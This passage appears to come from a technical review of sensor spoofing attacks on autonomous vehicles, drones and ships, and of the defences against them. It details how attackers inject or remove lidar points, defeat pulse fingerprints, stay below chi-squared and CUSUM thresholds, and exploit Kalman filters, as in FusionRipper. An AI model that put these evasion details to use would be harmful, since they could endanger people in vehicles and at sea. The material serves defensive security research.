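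Shin, Son and colleagues (2016), in *Sampling Race*, showed that a fast attacker evades both tests. A digital system reads its sensor only at intervals. If the attacker detects that the emitter has switched off and stops transmitting before the next sample, the system records no signal, just as it would without an attack. The experiment used an infrared sensor that counts drops in a medical infusion pump. The attacker's equipment, built around a cheap hobbyist circuit board, reacted in 2.8 microseconds, while PyCRA's original design took a sample every 5 microseconds. Faster sampling would help, but an attacker could overcome it by buying faster electronics.

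Having to react to each signal limits an attacker more when the sensor measures distance. The attacker can respond to a lidar pulse only after it reaches their device, so the false object appears behind the device, 150 metres farther back for every microsecond of reaction time. A delay of 2.8 microseconds would put it 420 metres behind, beyond the maximum range of every lidar that Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues tested. To place an object nearer, the attacker has to predict the next pulse, and if the lidar withheld that pulse, the false return would reveal the attack. A lidar that fired 300,000 pulses a second and withheld one in a thousand would run this test 300 times a second. It would also raise false alarms, since light from another vehicle's lidar can arrive during a pause.

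### Randomised timing

Many newer lidars vary the interval between pulses. Manufacturers introduced this to stop nearby lidars from interfering with one another, but it also prevents an attacker from predicting the next pulse. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues studied three older lidars and six newer ones. Five of the newer models randomise their timing, and the sixth marks its pulses with a fingerprint.

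The team injected more than 6,000 false points into the Velodyne VLP-16, an older model used in most earlier studies, and drew recognisable cars and people. It was the only model on which they could produce a chosen shape. Another older lidar fires two lasers at once, so each false pulse created a pair of points at the same distance. The Livox Horizon, a newer model, varied the interval between its pulses from 4.0 to 4.3 microseconds, which could displace a false point by up to 45 metres. It still registered more than 19,000 false points, but they formed a random cloud.

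A detector can still classify a random cloud of points as a car. The team modeled the attack mathematically from its measurements and used the model to place a false vehicle in recorded scenes. The table shows how often the same type of detector, trained on five different datasets, reported the vehicle. The last column is an average over the timing variation of five lidars.

| Training data | Fixed timing | Randomised timing |
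|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 88% | 10% |
| Waymo | 100% | 16% |
| KITTI | 100% | 30% |
| Lyft | 100% | 90% |
| nuScenes | 100% | 100% |

The detectors trained on Lyft and nuScenes data could recognise a vehicle from as few as ten points, so scattering the points hardly affected detection. Random timing in the sensor therefore protects a system only if its detector requires a reasonably complete shape. However, a stricter detector will miss more real vehicles that are distant or partly hidden.

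Randomised timing is much less effective against high-frequency removal, because the attacker does not need to know when the lidar fires. The attack removed about 80% of the Horizon's points within the affected angle.

### Pulse fingerprints

The Hesai XT32 lidar sends two pulses for each measurement and appears to vary the gap between them. It accepts an echo only if the gap matches. A high-frequency removal attack displaced 2.1% of its points. At those points, two attack pulses happened to have the right gap.

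The roughly 100 points that still got through could form the shape of a car, which was usually enough for the detectors to report one. In the simulations, a fingerprint of this strength therefore lowered the success of injection by only 3% on average. It lowered the success of removal by 63% on average compared with the VLP-16, because a real car that loses 100 points is still mostly visible.

That protection lasted until the team adapted its attack. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, reasoned that a fingerprint has to tolerate a small timing error, T_α. If attack pulses arrive at intervals of T_A, the chance that a pair passes is

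P = min(1, T_α/T_A)

If the tolerance were 20 nanoseconds, 2% of pulses fired at a million a second would pass, close to the measured rate. Pulses 20 nanoseconds apart would always pass. A laser firing that fast overheats and loses power, so the adapted attack fires rapidly only while the lidar is scanning the object to be hidden. On three commercial lidars with fingerprints, it removed at least 96% of the points within an area 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high. At 20 metres, that width covers about seven metres, enough to hide a car.

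A fingerprint with more pulses would be harder to match, but doubling the number of pulses doubles the laser power, which could harm people's eyes. Weaker pulses would be safer but would shorten the lidar's range.

Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, avoid adding pulses by also varying the brightness of the two they have. For each measurement k, their chip chooses a random gap Δt_k and a random brightness ratio r_k, and accepts a returning pair only if

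|Δt − Δt_k| ≤ τ and |r − r_k| ≤ ε

where Δt and r are the measured values, and τ and ε are the permitted errors. Distance and dark surfaces weaken both pulses equally, so the ratio survives the journey. Stray attack pulses may have the right gap, but they are unlikely to have the right ratio as well.

The team aimed the high-frequency attack at a prototype with a pedestrian standing 40 metres away. Every measurement failed without the fingerprint and the pedestrian was not visible, while 73% succeeded with it and the pedestrian could be seen. All measurements succeeded when there was no attack, so the check rejected no genuine echoes in this test. However, the test was indoors, and the chip did not yet do the checking. The researchers scanned the scene at two laser strengths and applied the brightness check to the recordings afterwards. They did not try the faster attack that defeated the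 commercial fingerprints. They note that a further defence would be needed against an attacker who relays the lidar's own pulses, because a faithful copy keeps both the gap and the ratio.

### Randomised radar waveforms

A radar can vary the slope, starting frequency and timing of its sweeps. If an attacker imitates a sweep that rises by 10 megahertz per microsecond, but the radar has switched to 11, the difference between the two signals grows by one megahertz every microsecond. Over a 30-microsecond sweep, the difference spreads across 30 megahertz, whereas a real echo would give one sharp frequency. The false signal then raises the noise level instead of appearing as an object, though this noise can still mask weak echoes.

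As with lidar, an attacker can record each sweep and send it back immediately, which reproduces any random choice the radar makes. The copy arrives late, so the false object appears farther away than the attacker. Radar also measures speed from the Doppler shift, the change in frequency caused by motion, and this allows a further test. If an object's distance shrinks by ten metres each second while its Doppler shift indicates that it is standing still, at least one of the measurements is false. To pass this test, an attacker must shift the copy's frequency to match its changing delay.

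Some lidars also transmit continuously and compare the returning light with a copy of what they sent. This helps them ignore light from other lasers, but Nonaka and colleagues regard the cost of these lidars as a barrier to their use in ordinary cars.

### Occlusion, shadows and stability over time

Software can also test whether a point cloud is physically possible. This suits systems already in use because it needs no new sensor. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) examined why 60 false points had been enough in earlier attacks to make a detector report a car a few metres ahead, when a real car at that distance produces about 2,000 lidar points. It found that detectors accept cars with few points because real cars hidden behind other vehicles also produce few. The detectors had not learned that a nearby car with nothing in front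 of it must produce many points. An attack based on this flaw succeeded about 80% of the time across three types of detector.

Their check, CARLO, examines each vehicle that the detector reports. A solid car blocks laser beams, so the box drawn around it should contain little empty space that beams have crossed, and few points should appear directly behind it. CARLO rejects vehicles that fail these tests. It lowered the attack's mean success rate to 5.5%, and a redesigned detector that learns from the lidar's viewpoint lowered it to 2.3%. The team reports that neither defense harmed normal performance.

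Those results assume that an attacker can inject at most 200 points, the limit of the team's own equipment. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues later injected more than 6,000, enough to draw a complete car, and warned that checks of this kind may fail against such an attack. They managed this only on the VLP-16, so CARLO may still be useful on lidars with randomised timing, where false points are hard to arrange into a solid surface. CARLO cannot help when an attacker removes a car, because the detector then produces no box for it to check.

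Other methods look for the empty region that a real object casts behind it, like a shadow, or follow points from one frame to the next, since false objects tend to be unsteady. Even with the improved equipment, the false shapes on the VLP-16 moved towards and away from the lidar with a standard deviation of about 35 centimetres between frames, unlike a parked car. Better electronics could make the false shapes steadier.

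An attacker can also evade a stability test by keeping each change within the test's tolerance. Robots often work out their own motion by aligning each lidar scan with earlier ones, a technique called SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping). To exclude errors, the software ignores pairs of points that are further apart than a set limit, such as a metre. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) inject a false wall that moves steadily towards or away from the robot, with each step just within the limit. The software includes the wall in its alignment and calculates that the robot has moved.

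In simulations with three SLAM programs, this attack caused a position error of at least three metres in 87.2% of trials, compared with 22.8% for a wall that stayed still. It succeeded almost every time in indoor experiments, which again used the VLP-16 lidar. Nagata and colleagues expect randomised timing or fingerprints to limit the attack, because it depends on placing points precisely.

*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) explains that a high-frequency attack makes the affected part of the point cloud nearly random, leaving no structure from which to recover the scene. Software can detect the noise but cannot tell which points are real. The paper's method instead attempts to recover the scene from the full waveform, the receiver's record of light intensity over time, which most commercial lidars do not make available.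 Without the waveform, a drone should treat the affected sector as unseen, because failing to detect a boat in random points does not show that the water is empty.

### Sound and motion sensors

To protect SLAM, Nagata and colleagues compare the lidar's estimate of motion with one from inertial sensors. In simulation, the comparison caught 97% of spoofing errors, and 96% of its alarms were correct. The method relies on accurate readings from the inertial sensors, but sound can falsify those too.

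A chip-sized accelerometer contains a tiny mass on springs. Acceleration moves the mass, and a circuit measures how far it moves. Like a child's swing, the mass has a natural frequency at which small pushes build up into a large movement. Sound at that frequency shakes the mass even when the drone is still. A gyroscope has a similar moving part and the same weakness.

The vibration is much faster than any real movement of the drone, but sampling can make it look slow. Suppose a sensor takes 1,000 readings a second and its mass vibrates 5,000 times a second. Every reading comes at the same point in the mass's swing, so the output is a constant acceleration. At 5,001 vibrations a second, the output rises and falls once a second. Trippel, Weisse and colleagues showed that an attacker can use sound in this way to make accelerometers output values of the attacker's choice. *A Minimalist Approach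 to Formalizing Analog Sensor Security* (Yan, Shin and colleagues, 2020) describes a case in which sound steered a toy car controlled by the tilt of a phone, while the phone lay still.

Yan and colleagues treat such an attack as a chain of steps and note that a defender needs to block only one. Shielding blocks the first step, in which sound enters the sensor. Foam or a sealed case weakens the sound but adds weight and traps heat, and vibration can still travel through the frame.

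A low-pass filter, which removes fast vibrations, blocks a later step of the attack. The filter has to come before sampling, because after sampling the false signal has the same frequency as real motion. The amplifier before the filter also has to handle the vibration. If loud sound overloads the amplifier, it may cut off the peaks unevenly, leaving a constant error that passes through the filter. The sensor can also take readings at slightly irregular times. The vibration then produces scattered values instead of a smooth false movement, and the scatter is a warning sign.

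A second sensor helps detect an injected signal only if it differs from the first. Two gyroscopes of the same model resonate at nearly the same frequency, so one tone can distort both readings in the same way. If the models are different, a tone that shakes one leaves the other almost undisturbed, and their readings diverge. A disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong, so a drone that has to keep flying needs a third. An attacker could play a separate tone for each model, but would have to adjust loudness and frequency until all the false readings agreed. The threshold for flagging a disagreement also has to allow for propeller vibration, which affects each model differently.

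### Light and radio interference in cameras

A bright beam can saturate a camera's pixels and blank out part of the picture. Many cameras read an image one row at a time, so a light that flickers during the readout appears as stripes. Software can check whether the stripes stay aligned with the rows when the camera turns, which stripes painted on an object would not do. A camera can also vary its exposure time at random so that the attacker cannot control where the stripes fall. Neither method detects a steady image projected on to a wall, because the camera records it correctly.

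Strong radio waves can change pixel values by inducing voltages in the image sensor or its cable. Many image sensors have a border of covered pixels that engineers use to measure electrical noise. Light cannot reach these pixels, so an unusual signal there points to interference. This check resembles PyCRA's silent moments, but it takes the dark reading from separate pixels instead of at a separate time. The check misses interference that affects only the exposed pixels.

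### What an attacker has to match

Timing is the hardest requirement for adding an object to a lidar's view. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues achieved errors of 10 centimetres within a frame and 35 centimetres between frames on the VLP-16, which correspond to about 0.7 and 2.3 nanoseconds. That precision does not help an attacker draw a shape if the lidar randomises its firing. Removing an object does not require precise timing, because the attacker only has to fire often enough, so current single-sensor checks are weaker against removal than against added objects.

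The attacker's false pulse must be brighter than the real echo, which sets a lower limit on its power. This is harder to achieve when the laser fires faster, because it heats up. A defender could also set an upper limit and reject echoes that are too bright for their distance, but road signs and number plates return very bright echoes too. To defeat the fingerprint by Nonaka and colleagues, the attacker would have to match the ratio between two pulses as well as exceed the strength of the real echo.

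An attacker's false pulse can change how far away a point seems to a lidar but not its direction, because the lidar takes the direction from where it is pointing. The attacker also has to keep the beam on the sensor. At 100 metres, a one-degree aiming error puts the beam about 1.7 metres off target, so the 2025 attack on moving cars needed automatic tracking.

*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) considers an attacker who avoids these demands by planting malicious software in the lidar and activating it remotely with a modulated signal. The software could alter the points after the lidar checks its echoes, so neither random timing nor a fingerprint would expose the change.

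## Does comparing several sources expose a false reading?

A sensor can pass every check on its own signal and still give a wrong reading. A second source may reveal the error if the two disagree by more than their ordinary errors explain. The second source can be of a different kind. The patrol drone can compare its satellite position with the distance flown according to its inertial sensors, with a position calculated from mobile phone masts, or with a prediction from its own earlier data.

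### The residual test

To judge whether a residual is suspiciously large, the system scales it by the error it expects. The most common way to do this is the chi-squared test, set out in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017):

rₖ = yₖ − ŷₖ

zₖ = rₖᵀ Σ⁻¹ rₖ, with an alarm if zₖ > α

Here k numbers the checks, yₖ is the reading, ŷₖ is the predicted reading and rₖ is the residual. If a reading has several components, such as north and east, rₖ is a column of numbers and rₖᵀ is the same numbers written as a row. The covariance matrix Σ describes how much each component of the residual normally varies and whether the components tend to vary together. The result, zₖ, is a single number, and α is the threshold. If residuals from genuine readings are normally distributed around zero, zₖ follows the chi-squared distribution, which gives the false alarm rate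 for any α.

When the components err independently, zₖ is the sum of (residual ÷ standard deviation)² over all of them. Suppose the drone's residuals have a standard deviation of 5 metres along its direction of flight and 2 metres across it. A 6-metre residual along the direction of flight gives zₖ = 1.44, while a 6-metre residual across it gives zₖ = 9. For two components and a false alarm rate of 5%, the threshold α is 5.99, so only the sideways residual raises an alarm. The average number of checks between false alarms is one divided by the false alarm rate, so at one check per second, a 5% rate produces a false alarm every 20 seconds on average.

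The chi-squared test judges each reading separately, so it can miss a small error that persists. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total instead:

Cₖ = max(0, Cₖ₋₁ + zₖ − b), with an alarm if Cₖ > τ

The total Cₖ starts at zero and returns to zero after an alarm. The test subtracts the bias b at every check and raises an alarm when the total crosses the threshold τ. The bias has to be larger than the average of zₖ when there is no attack, or the total would climb anyway. For a reading with one component, that average is 1. With b = 1.5 and τ = 15, a constant false shift of one standard deviation raises the average of zₖ to 2, so the total grows by about half a unit per check and crosses the threshold after roughly 30 checks. A chi-squared test with a 5% false alarm rate would flag about 17% of the same readings, and an operator could easily mistake those for false alarms.

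*Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) studies a compromise, a test that evaluates a fixed number of recent residuals together. It also notes that no exact formula gives the CUSUM threshold for a chosen false alarm rate, although designers can approximate the threshold as closely as they like.

An adaptive attacker can also evade CUSUM, according to *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (2020), by choosing false readings that keep the total at or below τ. Suppose residuals have a standard deviation of 5 metres and the attacker controls each one exactly. The chi-squared test (α = 3.84) then allows a constant residual of 9.8 metres, and CUSUM (b = 1.5) allows one of 6.1 metres. The harm a residual of that size can do depends on where the next prediction comes from.

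### How a slow drift escapes

Suppose the drone compares the displacement measured by satellite with the displacement measured by its inertial sensors over each 10-second interval, and raises an alarm if they differ by more than 5 metres. A spoofer adds a false drift of 0.4 metres per second. After 10 seconds the two displacements differ by 4 metres, so there is no alarm. The drone then starts the next comparison from the false satellite position, which resets the difference to zero. After five minutes it has passed 30 checks and its position is wrong by 120 metres.

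The example assumes that the drone knows its true speed at the start of each window. Inertial sensors measure changes in speed, so the starting speed must come from another source. If it came from the satellite signals, the prediction would already include the false 0.4 metres per second, and a steady drift would leave almost no residual.

A longer window gives the drift more time to build up. Over 20 seconds it would reach 8 metres and trigger the 5-metre alarm. But the inertial estimate also gets worse with time. If an accelerometer has a constant error a, the error in the distance after T seconds is

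½·a·T²

The threshold has to rise by this amount, or the drone's own sensor would set off the alarm. The fastest drift that never triggers an alarm is therefore (5 + ½aT²)/T metres per second. The table shows how far that drift can move the reported position in five minutes, for two accelerometers.

| Window | Undetected error after five minutes, a = 0.01 m/s² | Undetected error after five minutes, a = 0.0001 m/s² |
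|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 165 m | 150 m |
| 30 s | 95 m | 50 m |
| 60 s | 115 m | 26 m |
| 300 s | 455 m | 9.5 m |

With the poorer accelerometer, the check works best with a window of about 30 seconds and gets weaker with a longer one. With the better accelerometer, lengthening the window keeps improving the check up to five minutes. Real sensors have further errors. For example, an error of a tenth of a degree in the drone's estimated tilt makes part of gravity register as a sideways acceleration of 0.017 m/s², which is more than the error of the poorer accelerometer in the table.

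Even a fast drift can take a while to detect. *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles* (2022) describes an earlier method that averaged residuals over time and took 15 seconds to detect a drift of 5 metres per second. By then the position would be 75 metres off, far too much for a car. The paper instead favours comparing small, sudden movements, such as when a gust shakes an aircraft or a rough road shakes a car. Inertial sensors register each jolt at once, and the carrier phase of a genuine satellite signal shows the same jolts because it tracks motion much more finely than an ordinary position fix. A spoofer would have to measure the victim's jolts and reproduce them in real time. Earlier versions of this idea were either too slow, because they did not use carrier phase, or too expensive, because they needed high-grade inertial sensors.

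Phones also contain inertial sensors, but the evidence for them is more limited. Argo and colleagues describe a method that compares average motion estimates from the two sources. Its developers tried it on two smartphones with no spoofer present, so the trial could measure false alarms but not detections.

### How many false sensors a system can tolerate

With three sources, a system can hope to outvote a false one. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out how far this can go. They describe the system with two equations:

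x(t+1) = A·x(t)

y(t) = C·x(t) + e(t)

The state x(t) contains the quantities to be estimated, such as position and speed. The matrix A describes how the state changes from one step to the next, and C describes what each of the p sensors would report in that state. The attack e(t) is zero for every uncorrupted sensor and can take any value for a corrupted one. The system is given A and C, but not the set of sensors the attacker controls. That set stays the same throughout, and the readings contain no noise.

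Under these assumptions, no method can guarantee recovery of the true state once half or more of the sensors are corrupt. If two of four sensors report that a boat is at the harbour mouth and the other two put it a kilometre out to sea, either pair could be the corrupt one. The readings would be identical in both cases, so no algorithm can tell which pair is corrupt, however long it collects data. With five sensors, two of them corrupt, the three uncorrupted ones can be enough to determine the boat's position. For almost all choices of A and C, a system can tolerate any number of corrupt sensors below p/2.

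"Almost all" is a mathematical statement about randomly chosen matrices, and real vehicles may tolerate fewer corrupt sensors. The exact condition for tolerating q corrupt sensors is that any two possible states must produce different readings on more than 2q sensors. Suppose the drone has a satellite receiver and six inertial sensors. If it were 100 metres further north, only the satellite reading would change, because inertial sensors respond to motion, not location. Tolerating one corrupt sensor would require at least three separate sources of position, so the drone cannot tolerate any when estimating its absolute position.

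Identifying the corrupt sensors can also be slow. The best method looks for the smallest set of corrupt sensors that would explain all the readings, and its running time can grow exponentially with the number of sensors. Fawzi and colleagues propose a faster approximation, but it may tolerate fewer corrupt sensors.

### Attacks that leave no residual

An attack may also be invisible from the start. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, define an undetectable attack as one for which

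y(x₁, u, t) = y(x₂, 0, t) at all times t

The left side is the series of readings from a system that starts in state x₁ and comes under attack u. The right side is the series from a system that starts in state x₂ and is not under attack. If the two series are identical, no test that uses only the readings and a model of the system can tell the two cases apart.

If the operator switches on the drone in a harbour where a spoofer is already shifting every satellite position 100 metres north, the satellite and inertial readings match those of a drone that really is 100 metres further north, so every residual is as small as usual. The residuals also stay small if the false position drifts steadily from the start and the drone has no other measure of its speed. If the spoofing begins during the flight, the initial jump or change of speed increases the residuals, though the increase may be too small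 to stand out from the noise.

Pasqualetti and colleagues compare three kinds of monitor. A static monitor compares readings taken at the same moment. It misses every attack on the physical process, and an attacker can defeat it with false readings that agree with one another. A dynamic monitor also uses a model of how the system moves, so false readings must obey the laws of motion over time. An active monitor adds a secret signal. The drone could make small random turns, for example, which a replayed recording of an earlier flight would not contain. But against the most capable attacker, an active monitor has the same limits as a dynamic one. A spoofer who reports the drone's live position shifted by 100 metres also reproduces the secret turns.

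The proofs assume a linear system and an attacker who has unlimited computing power and knows the system's equations and its exact state at all times. Most real attackers know much less, but the constant shift in the harbour is a simple case that requires only the drone's live position. Attacks that are undetectable without noise remain undetectable with it, and noise can hide further attacks because a false signal can imitate the usual scatter.

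Both theorems hold however cleverly a system processes the readings, because they concern what the readings contain. To detect the attack, the system needs another measurement, one that the attack would have to change to stay hidden but cannot. In the harbour, the operator could enter the drone's surveyed launch position before take-off, which would make the 100-metre shift obvious.

### When the filter adopts the false position

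Most vehicles do more than compare their sensors. They use sensor fusion to combine them into one estimate, usually with a Kalman filter. The filter predicts the position from the inertial sensors and then moves the prediction part of the way towards each new measurement. In one dimension,

x_new = x + K·(y − x), where K = P/(P + R)

Here x is the predicted position, y is the measured position, P is the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the prediction error and R is the variance of the measurement error. The weight K is close to zero when P is much smaller than R and close to one when P is much larger. Before using a measurement, the filter normally applies the chi-squared test to the residual, with P + R as the expected variance, and discards outliers.

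Greater uncertainty in the prediction helps an attacker in two ways, because P appears in both the weight and the test. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 centimetres for the prediction and 30 for the satellite position. The weight is then 0.1 and the test accepts residuals of up to 62 centimetres, so one false measurement can move the estimate by about 6 centimetres. If the prediction's standard deviation rises to 30 centimetres, the weight becomes 0.5 and the test accepts residuals of up to 83 centimetres, so one false measurement can move the estimate by about 42 centimetres.

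*Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) reports this weakness in Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software. Apollo combined inertial sensors, GPS and a lidar that matched its scans to a stored map. The lidar supplied five positions for every one from GPS, so it normally corrected a false GPS position quickly. In simulated data without noise, the worst ten-second attack moved the estimated position by less than 8 centimetres. On a recorded drive, the team searched exhaustively for the most harmful false positions, but 76% of ten-second attacks still moved the estimate by less than the roughly 90 centimetres needed to put a car off a local road.

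But in 14% of the ten-second periods, the error grew exponentially and passed two metres. This happened when ordinary sensor noise had made the filter's estimate or the lidar's position uncertain. As the estimate moved towards the false GPS position, it moved further from the correct lidar position, until the outlier test, which was meant to exclude false readings, rejected the lidar.

The team built FusionRipper, an attack that waits for such a moment and then rapidly enlarges the error. On six recorded drives, with two minutes per attempt and the best settings for each drive, the error grew large enough to take the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts and into the opposite lane in at least 91.3%. With settings chosen in advance from other drives, the averages were 84.2% and 80.7%. Random false positions succeeded in only 3.7% and 0.2% of attempts on one of the drives, so the attack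 depends on its timing.

FusionRipper is hard to carry out because the attacker has to drive behind the victim, track its position to within centimetres, and take over its GPS receiver. When the errors in the spoofed position were three times as large as the team expected, success on one drive fell to 84.3% and 74.2%. The team fed false positions into recorded data, and in a simulator they made the complete Apollo software steer a car into a barrier and a stop sign, but they did not attack a real vehicle.

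As a defence, Shen and colleagues suggest using a camera to track the lane markings. If the fused position is in the middle of the lane while the camera shows the car crossing the line, something is wrong. This works because the camera's reading is not fed into the filter, so a false GPS position cannot override it. The check would raise false alarms during intentional lane changes or where the markings are worn, and nobody had measured how often. It also cannot restore the correct position, because the camera shows where the car is within its lane but not how far along the road.

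### One object that hides from camera and lidar

Cars also combine sensors to find obstacles. A laser that creates a fake car in the lidar data does not normally put a matching one in the camera image, so designers have treated the combination as a defence. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, looked for a single object that both sensors would miss. They started with the shape of an ordinary item, such as a traffic cone, and had a computer adjust its surface until neither detector in the car's software recognised it. The result resembles a slightly damaged cone. Changing the shape alters both the lidar points and the shading in the camera image, whereas a sticker would affect only the image.

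In digital tests on 100 recorded scenes for each type of object, both detectors missed the altered object more than 90% of the time. The physical evidence is more limited:

| Test | Normal object | Altered object |
|---|---|---|
| Full-size cube, real car, lidar only | Detected in 84 of 99 frames | Detected in 1 of 108 frames |
| Cone at about one-seventh scale, camera and lidar | Detected at 19 of 20 positions | Detected at 2 of 20 positions |
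| Cone in a driving simulator, camera and lidar | 0 collisions in 100 runs | 100 collisions in 100 runs |

Cao and colleagues designed the attack with full knowledge of the detection software, though objects made for one version also worked against other versions about 75% of the time. The attack targeted systems that use fixed rules to combine the finished results of the two detectors. They did not test systems in which a single network learns from both sensors together.

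Some defences helped a little. Smoothing the input reduced the attack's success to 66% without affecting the detection of normal cones, and retraining the camera's detector on altered objects reduced it to 69%. Neither figure accounts for an attacker who adapts to the defence. Adding radar might make the attack harder, but the object's shape affects radar echoes too. Both sensors received light from the object, but the networks that interpreted the data failed. A simple check for any solid object in the lane might therefore have detected it, but would also make the car brake for harmless debris.

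### False agreement

An attacker can also try to make two sensors report the same nonexistent object. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) simulated this in 400 scenes from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. The simulation inserted a picture of a car or pedestrian into the camera image and a matching cluster of points into the lidar data, 20 to 40 metres ahead of the vehicle. The detector accepted 342 of the 400 phantoms (176 of 200 cars and 166 of 200 pedestrians). Its average confidence was 0.75 for the cars and 0.56 for the pedestrians, and the attack counted as a success above 0.5.

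Khan and Hasan do not report how often the detector would have accepted the lidar points without the picture, or the picture without the points, so it is unclear how much the agreement between them mattered. They took the inserted objects from recordings of real cars and pedestrians, so a high acceptance rate is not surprising. They also did not test any defence designed to look for inconsistencies, such as shadows missing from the point cloud or an object that suddenly appears.

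The attack has been simulated only by editing data. The simulation is evidence that a detector may accept matching false data, but it does not show that anyone can produce such data outside a computer. On a road, an attacker would have to project an infrared image where the camera sees it, inject points into the lidar at the corresponding place, and keep the two aligned within about a tenth of a second while the car moves. Sunlight would weaken the projection. Injecting the points would be especially difficult, since Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues could make a chosen shape appear in the data of only one of the nine lidars they examined.

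### Checking satellites against Wi-Fi and mobile networks

A phone can check its satellite position against one estimated from nearby Wi-Fi access points and mobile phone masts, because a satellite spoofer does not change those signals. *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* combines these network positions with data from the phone's motion sensors. Network positions are noisy but their errors do not build up over time, while motion sensors are precise for a few seconds and then drift. The method takes the last 15 or so positions from each source, fits a smooth path that agrees with the measured speed and acceleration, and estimates how uncertain each path is. It then combines the positions, giving more weight to the more certain sources, and compares the result with the satellite position. It tries to exclude suspect satellite positions before it calculates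 the next path, unlike a Kalman filter that has already accepted a false position.

The researchers first tested it on the driving data and simulated spoofing that Shen and colleagues had used for FusionRipper, to which they added simulated network positions. With all sources combined, it detected 88.2% of false positions at a false alarm rate of 5%, and 98.7% at a rate of 10%. The FusionRipper strategy therefore seems much less effective when the vehicle has a separate estimate of position and a test independent of the fused result.

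The results were much weaker with real phones and real spoofing signals at Jammertest in 2024. The table compares the two settings for a version of the method that used network positions but not motion sensors.

| False alarm rate | Detected, simulated networks | Detected, phones at Jammertest |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 36% |
| 15% | 96% | 54% |

The Norwegian village where the test took place has few masts and access points, so the phones received a network position only every three to ten seconds, and sometimes none for long stretches. Motion sensors raised the detection rate there by up to 32%. The method can also replace a false position with its own estimate. At Jammertest this reduced the median error from 170 metres to 36, but the mean fell only from 371 to 261 because the method missed many false positions.

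These rates apply to single positions. A practical system would need several alarms in a row before it acted, and the study did not examine how to combine them. It also assumed that the attacker might block the Wi-Fi and mobile signals but would not falsify them. A drone several kilometres out at sea would receive few of these signals even if nobody blocked them.

### When two sources are independent

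The probability that two sources are both false is

P(A and B false) = P(A false) × P(B false, given that A is false)

For ordinary faults, the last term is often equal to the probability that B fails, but an attacker tries to bring it close to one. Independence therefore depends on the attack as well as the sensors. A camera and a lidar are largely independent when someone fires a laser at the lidar, but much less so when someone puts a specially shaped cone on the road.

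A designer can judge a pair of sources by asking what single action would falsify both in a matching way. One spoofer can do this to two satellite receivers on the same drone. Using GPS and Galileo together adds little protection, because the spoofer can imitate both from the same antenna. A satellite receiver and an inertial sensor are a better pair, because a spoofed radio signal does not change the accelerometer's readings. This advantage lasts only until the system uses the satellite position to reset the inertial estimate.

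Sources can also depend on each other through stored data. Companies build many Wi-Fi location databases from phone reports that list the access points a phone detects and its satellite position. Long-lasting spoofing in one area could therefore put errors into the database that phones later use to check their satellite position. A map surveyed before the spoofing began would not contain these errors.

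An attacker who cannot falsify the second source may be able to remove it, for example by jamming the mobile network or dazzling the camera. The comparison then produces no residual, so software that alarms only on a large residual will not raise an alarm. The drone should record such a position as unchecked and widen its estimate of the possible error while the second source is missing.

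## How can the identity and position that a ship, aircraft or drone broadcasts be checked?

A broadcast differs from a sensor reading because the sender chooses what it contains. Each AIS message carries a ship's identity number, called the MMSI, with its position, speed and course. International rules require AIS on ships of more than 300 gross tons and on all passenger ships. Aircraft broadcast similar information through ADS-B. Small drones use Remote ID, which broadcasts the drone's identity and position and the location of its operator or take-off point over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth.

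In ordinary use, receivers cannot authenticate these broadcasts. Anyone with a suitable radio can send a correctly formatted message under any identity. If the patrol drone receives a message identifying its sender as a fishing boat two kilometres ahead, this establishes only that somebody sent the message.

### Lying crews, misled crews and invented ships

A false AIS position can come from a crew that lies, a crew that has been deceived, or an outsider who invents the ship.

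A crew can falsify its ship's position by changing what the transponder sends, while the ship's GPS works correctly. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* calls this self-spoofing and gives the example of the *Hyperion*, a sanctioned tanker that broadcast false inland positions near Vladivostok while other ships on the same route reported nothing unusual. The crew could have switched AIS off, but insurers and ports treat a missing signal as a warning sign. The false positions are meant for distant observers, since anyone in the port can see the ship.

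The crew of the *MSC Antonia* was deceived, and the ship's transponder broadcast the false position. A monitoring system that classified the broadcast as deliberate deception by the crew would not identify the ship as one that needed a warning.

In the third case, there may be no ship at the reported position. In February 2021, nine Swedish Navy vessels appeared on AIS, apparently on manoeuvres, and the navy confirmed that the positions were false. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* describes this case and an earlier, more innocent one, in which somebody running simulated yacht races fed the yachts' positions into a public AIS website. Those positions were never broadcast by radio, so a ship nearby would have received nothing. A drone that takes ship positions from an internet feed can therefore receive false ones even if nobody transmits a false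 signal near it.

### Impossible movements and duplicate identities

The easiest check is whether a ship could have made the movements it broadcasts. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, a paper from Georgia Tech, applies three rules to each ship. The first uses a Kalman filter to predict the ship's next position, assuming constant speed and heading, and flags any report more than 5 kilometres from the prediction. The second flags any speed above 60 knots (111 km/h), well above the 35 to 45 knots of a fast patrol boat. The third flags positions on land, with a margin of a kilometre around the coast.

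A single violation means little, because 36% of the ships had at least one report more than 5 kilometres from its predicted position. The team therefore counted an episode only if at least 70% of the reports in a 30-minute window broke a rule. This left 17,936 episodes on 2,663 ships.

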